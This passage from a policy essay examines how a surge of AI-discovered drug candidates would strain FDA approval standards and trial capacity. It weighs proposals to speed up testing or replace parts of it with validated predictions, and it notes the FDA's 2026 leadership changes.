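Higher prices for proven drugs would give companies a reason to finish their trials, but they wouldn't supply the patients. The shortage of trial patients will matter more if AI produces many more candidate drugs. By late 2023, companies built around AI and their partners had brought 75 molecules into human trials, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026). If that number grew tenfold, regulators would have to decide which parts of testing to speed up or replace with predictions, and which drugs to test first.

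### What changes when candidates multiply

Even if the FDA kept the same standard, ten times as many candidates of the same quality would mean ten times as many false approvals. The table assumes one final trial per drug, with 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate.

| Candidates | Share that work | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
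| 100 | 10% | 9 | About 2 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 90 | About 22 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9 | About 25 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 360 | 15 | 4% |

If the number of candidates rises from 100 to 1,000 and the same share of them work, the odds for an individual patient don't change. But about 22 useless drugs are on sale instead of 2, each with its own price, side effects and patients who want to keep taking it.

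If cheap software leads companies to test weaker ideas, a much larger share of the drugs that pass will be useless. If the 1,000 candidates include only as many working drugs as the original 100 did, that share will be nearly three-quarters. To bring it back to one in five, the FDA would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.23%, which would require about 60% more patients in each trial. If AI instead raises the share of candidates that work to 40%, the present standard is stricter than it needs to be.

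The FDA could estimate what share of new drug candidates work by tracking how many final trials succeed. About 3% would succeed if one candidate in a hundred worked, 11% if one in ten did, and 38% if four in ten did. If the agency tracked this rate every year, it could tighten or relax its approval standard without guessing how good the new drugs are.

In rare diseases, the supply of patients may run out first. A hundred trials as large as the second trial of the ALS drug AMX0035 would need 66,400 people, about twice the number of Americans living with ALS, many of whom are too ill to join. Sharing a control group reduces the number needed, but a joint trial of ten drugs would still need more than half as many people as ten separate trials.

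If AI-discovered drugs kept up their good record in Phase 1, they would add to the crowding. Nearly 250 of every 1,000 drugs entering Phase 1 would reach Phase 3, instead of about 130, and Phase 3 trials need by far the most patients. The FDA also has a limited number of reviewers. Karim Mikhail, the acting head of its centre for biological products, conceded in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that the agency's system for advising companies before their first human trial can't meet demand at scale.

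More patients will also have a particular drug to ask for. If companies run small trials of 40 useless ALS drugs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look effective by luck at the usual significance threshold, and that is the drug families will hear about. They would campaign for it in good faith, citing a positive randomised trial. Regulators should therefore consider how many other drugs companies have tried for the disease, as well as this drug's results.

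Some requests will come from individuals. OpenAI describes Valius Sciences, a company that uses ChatGPT to help analyse rare cancers. In its first eight months, Valius examined tumours from 15 clients and found treatments for each client that doctors could plausibly try. Four clients were already using the FDA's single-patient route for experimental drugs. These findings don't show that any of the treatments work, but each one may lead another patient to request a drug from its sponsor and then seek the FDA's permission to use it.

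### What AI companies and their critics want

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for changing drug approval rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He expects AI to send regulators many more drugs, with larger benefits and fewer side effects. He thinks agencies designed the present system assuming that most candidates don't work or aren't safe, and that AI will "jam or overload" it without reform. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept simulations in place of some tests. He also wants "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval".

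Setting the standards early is a good idea because it takes few resources, doesn't commit the FDA to anything until the methods work, and could spare companies years of tests that are no longer needed. But the agencies' pessimism is based on experience, and AI-discovered drugs haven't yet done better than others in Phase 2.

If AI produces drugs that work extremely well, ordinary trials will often show it quickly, as the first AZT trial did. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many. A lower standard of proof would therefore help drugs whose benefit is small or doubtful more than the drugs Amodei is most excited about.

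OpenAI asks for less in a paper published in April 2026, and none of its proposals would lower the standard for approval. It blames the delay mainly on trials, whose average length rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018, while the FDA's own reviews have shortened since 1992 from 26.6 months to 9.9. OpenAI wants governments to make medical data easier for researchers to use, with privacy protections, and to give universities access to advanced AI. It also wants governments to pay for more laboratories and trial capacity and to train more scientists to use AI.

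Both companies sell AI to researchers, and would probably sell more if regulators accepted its predictions in place of experiments. OpenAI also promotes ChatGPT throughout its paper, and its proposal for universities could bring it customers. These financial interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims about what AI can do. But trials are slow regardless of those interests, and more trial capacity would also help drugs discovered without AI.

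Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, had already challenged a bolder prediction by Amodei, who speculated in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better drugs would cut clinical trials to about a year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), she replied that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with how long it takes. However good the drug is, researchers still have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them.

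Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones. Researchers can test drugs for it in rats whose ovaries they have removed, and the results predict human responses unusually well. About 84% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a trial typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap older drugs probably discourage investors too, but the example still shows that trials can be long and expensive even when their success rate is high.

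Teslo also argues that AI can't become much better at predicting what drugs do in people until it has more data from people. Faster early trials would supply that data, so they could improve the next generation of drugs as well as the current one.

Epstein and Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, propose that the FDA identify the uncertainty that each major piece of evidence it demands is meant to resolve. Under their rule, the agency would accept a model or a smaller study if either could resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else could.

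Their example of a dispensable trial involves biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological drugs. Laboratory tests can sometimes show that a copy matches the original so closely that a new trial in patients would add little. Niazi develops biological drugs, so he has an interest in this argument. A new Alzheimer's drug aimed at an untested target does need a trial, because nobody knows whether acting on the target helps patients, and a model can't determine that. The rule is good because it makes a company explain which question its model answers. A program that accurately predicts how long a drug stays in the blood, for example, doesn't show whether the drug helps people with ALS, which is what those patients most want to know.

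### Ways to test drugs faster

Some proposals keep the same tests but remove the waiting before and after them. These proposals carry little risk of false approvals, because researchers still give the drug to patients and observe the results.

Most of the FDA's new measures in 2026 are of this kind. On 22 June the US health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up the country's clinical research, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). Mikhail writes that a Phase 1 trial can take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China. He partly blames companies' habit of sending the FDA more data than it needs, for fear that the agency will put their trials on hold. The FDA has specified what manufacturing data it wants before a first human trial, and estimates that this could save a company 6 to 12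 months.

Under the pilot programme, a company prepares its application with an outside research institution, such as a university hospital. The company sends the FDA each part when it is ready, usually the laboratory and animal results first, then the manufacturing data and finally the trial plan. The agency comments as it goes. Its 30-day review starts only when the last part arrives, by which time the agency should have found most of the problems. Wicks (2026) points out in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the pilot mainly changes what happens before those 30 days. The institution may also run the trial, so it can start arranging ethics review and contracts early.

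That arrangement could save months, but an institution that will earn money from the trial has a reason to say the drug is ready for it. The FDA has conflict-of-interest rules for the pilot, and they should cover this. The agency launched the pilot on 15 September (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*) and took applications until 30 October. It is too early to know how much time the pilot saves.

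Australia goes further by having an ethics committee with scientific expertise review the plans for most early trials. The sponsor then only has to notify the national regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial. Teslo wants the United States to do the same for most ordinary pills but still require FDA permission for riskier treatments such as new gene therapies. She reports that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as American ones, but that figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. The FDA's formal review takes only 30 days, so most of any time saved would have to come from companies preparing less paperwork. American ethics boards would also need more toxicologists before they could take over the FDA's work.

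Faster Phase 1 trials will send drugs more quickly into the later phases, where patients are scarcest and shared trials help most. The FDA has revised its draft guidance on "master protocols", which let researchers test one drug in several diseases, or several drugs in one disease, under a single plan. A permanent network could use the same hospitals, forms and control group for each new drug. During the pandemic, Britain's RECOVERY trial showed how quickly a simple shared trial can enrol patients.

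Software can help by searching medical records for patients who qualify for a trial and by choosing hospitals likely to recruit well. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could cut the time drugs spend in trials by more than 20%. If each trial took 20% less time, the same hospitals could run 25% more trials in a year. That would help, but it would be far too few for a tenfold increase in candidates.

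Somebody will therefore have to choose which drugs to test first, and AI's predictions can help. If a shared ALS trial has room for five drugs and thirty companies apply, its organisers could rank them by the genetic evidence for each target, the early human results and the forecasts of any model with a good record. A wrong forecast could harm patients by delaying a good drug, but it wouldn't put a useless one on the market. The organisers should also keep a place or two for drugs that the model ranks low, to test whether those rankings are right.

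### Ways to replace tests with predictions

Other proposals would replace a test with a model's output. Amodei lists several, including simulated toxicology, synthetic control groups and surrogate endpoints found by AI. Epstein and Niazi would require developers to check such models against real patients' outcomes, not just other models, and to show reviewers the training data and the ways each model can fail. The amount of checking needed depends on the consequences of an error.

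A toxicology simulation only has to predict harm to people better than animal tests do. That isn't an impossible standard, because animal tests sometimes miss serious dangers. In London in 2006, six healthy men received TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived.

To show that it does, developers could test the model on several hundred drugs whose effects in people are known but were not in its training data. Researchers would then count how many dangerous drugs the model missed and how many the animal tests missed. The set should include a large number of drugs that harmed people, because if a model misses none of 100 dangerous drugs, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. Developers should also report results separately for unfamiliar types of molecule, for which a model has the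 least relevant data.

This is the easiest replacement to justify, because Phase 1 begins with a low dose and close monitoring, which limits the damage from a mistake. Companies could start by dropping tests in a second animal species. In May 2026 the FDA proposed fewer animal studies for some cancer drugs, and it has since drafted guidance on using computer models of the body to choose the first human dose for some complex treatments. In September it changed its regulations to recognise scientifically valid alternatives to animal tests. None of these methods can replace the later trials that look for rarer harms in patients.

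**Synthetic control groups.** A synthetic control group is an estimate of how patients would have done without the drug, based on other patients' records or a model trained on those records. It allows everyone in the trial to take the drug. OpenAI describes a planned trial in FOXG1 syndrome, a rare brain disorder, that will compare treated children with past medical records collected by the company Citizen Health.

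The case of AMT-130, the Huntington's treatment, has already shown how fragile such comparisons can be. In the first AMX0035 trial, patients on the drug declined 0.42 points a month more slowly than those on placebo. If a model's estimate of the placebo group's decline were off by that much, the error could make a useless drug look as good as AMX0035 did, or hide the benefit of a drug that worked.

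Researchers can check a synthetic control group against finished trials. They would hide the real placebo results from the model, have it predict them, and see whether the predictions lead to the same conclusion about the drug as the randomised comparison did. They should do this for many trials in the same disease, including recent ones and ones in which the drug failed. The model's typical error should be much smaller than the benefit the new trial is designed to detect. A model might meet that standard for a drug with a huge effect on a disease with a steady course, but probably not for a drug that modestly slows ALS.

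In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method from the American company Unlearn.AI that uses the same idea more cautiously. The trial keeps a randomised control group. Before treatment starts, a model predicts how each participant would do on placebo, and statisticians use the predictions to account for some of the variation between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real outcomes, the trial needs about 25% fewer people, and at 0.7 it needs about half as many. A poor model reduces the trial's size by less but doesn't bias the result in the drug's favour, because participants are still assigned at random. FDA guidance from 2023 allows this kind of adjustment in general terms, while the European agency endorsed a particular AI method. Companies should usually try this approach before asking to drop the control group.

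**AI-derived surrogates.** AI can measure an existing surrogate more consistently or find a new one. AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists score liver damage in biopsies, is an example of the first use. The FDA accepted it in December 2025, nine months after European regulators did. To validate it, researchers mainly had to compare its scores with experts' scores. They didn't have to show that a better score means a longer life, because the tool doesn't change what the score is used for.

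A new surrogate needs much more. Developers should find it using one set of randomised trials, then check that it predicts which drugs helped patients in trials whose data was not used to train the model. Those trials should cover drugs that work in different ways and include some that did harm, like the heart drugs in CAST. The developers must also settle the surrogate's formula before the new trial starts, because a program that searches thousands of blood proteins afterwards will always find some whose levels improved.

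Amodei thinks new surrogates are particularly important for ageing and for diseases that destroy nerve cells. Surrogates are also hardest to validate for these conditions. A model can't learn which blood test predicts a benefit in ALS from trials in which almost no drug benefited anyone. Trials of the first few effective drugs will have to measure how patients function and how long they live, and after that a surrogate could speed up testing of later drugs.

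Better access to old trial data would help wherever such trials exist. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis drugs. The main obstacles lay outside the science: different companies held the trial data, no company had much reason to pay for work that would also benefit its competitors, and the FDA's process was slow and hard to follow. Congress could require companies to share patient-level data, with names removed, a few years after each trial ends. This requirement would make more difference than another prediction program, and it fits OpenAI's request for better data.

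### The FDA's plans for AI and its changes of leadership

In April 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a proposed pilot that would use AI in early trials. Its *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026) lists possible uses such as recruiting patients, adjusting doses, spotting side effects and deciding whether a drug should go on to the next phase. The pilot is about how companies run trials, whether or not AI discovered the drug. By July, companies and academics were asking the agency to explain the pilot's goals and how it would measure success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

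The FDA suggested measuring how often decisions made with AI agree with decisions made in the usual way. That would be a poor test, because the usual way sends most drugs on to later trials that they fail. The FDA also asked how to measure whether better early decisions reduce late failures. That is much closer to what matters, though the answer will take years.

At the same time, the agency announced "real-time" trials, in which companies send it results while a trial is still running. It had already completed two test runs, according to ASHE's *FDA announces real-time clinical trials, request for information*. Earlier warning of side effects would protect patients. But results fluctuate from month to month, and officials could be tempted to act on results that look good by chance. The FDA should therefore agree with the company in advance on when it will review the results and which findings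 would lead it to act.

The people behind several of these plans have left. Makary resigned as commissioner on 12 May, and many of his senior managers followed. In *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, Turow (2026) explains that Makary had announced many policies in press releases, podcasts and journal articles instead of formal guidance, which makes them easy for a successor to drop. She listed the single-trial default, real-time trials and the agency's own use of AI among the policies in doubt. The June draft guidance has since kept the single-trial policy in a more careful form.

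Kyle Diamantas, who took over as acting commissioner, returned to the ordinary policymaking process, which gives companies rules they can rely on but is slow. Fakhouri, the former FDA official, told PharmaVoice that even the fastest new guidance would probably take a year, which is a long time in AI. She saw no change in the agency's policy on how drug companies use AI. RAPS (2026) reported that the FDA filled some of the gaps in September by appointing permanent heads of its drug and biologics centres and a deputy commissioner for AI.

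On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner as the next acting FDA commissioner. Diamantas's resignation took effect on 4 December, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. President Trump had withdrawn his nominee for the permanent post two weeks before Brenner's appointment, as CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* (2026) reported. Brenner is the agency's third leader since the spring. A drug that enters Phase 1 this winter is unlikely to reach a final decision before the mid-2030s. Its sponsor can't plan around the current commissioner's views, so it needs the FDA to put in writing which predictions it will accept and what evidence of their accuracy it wants.
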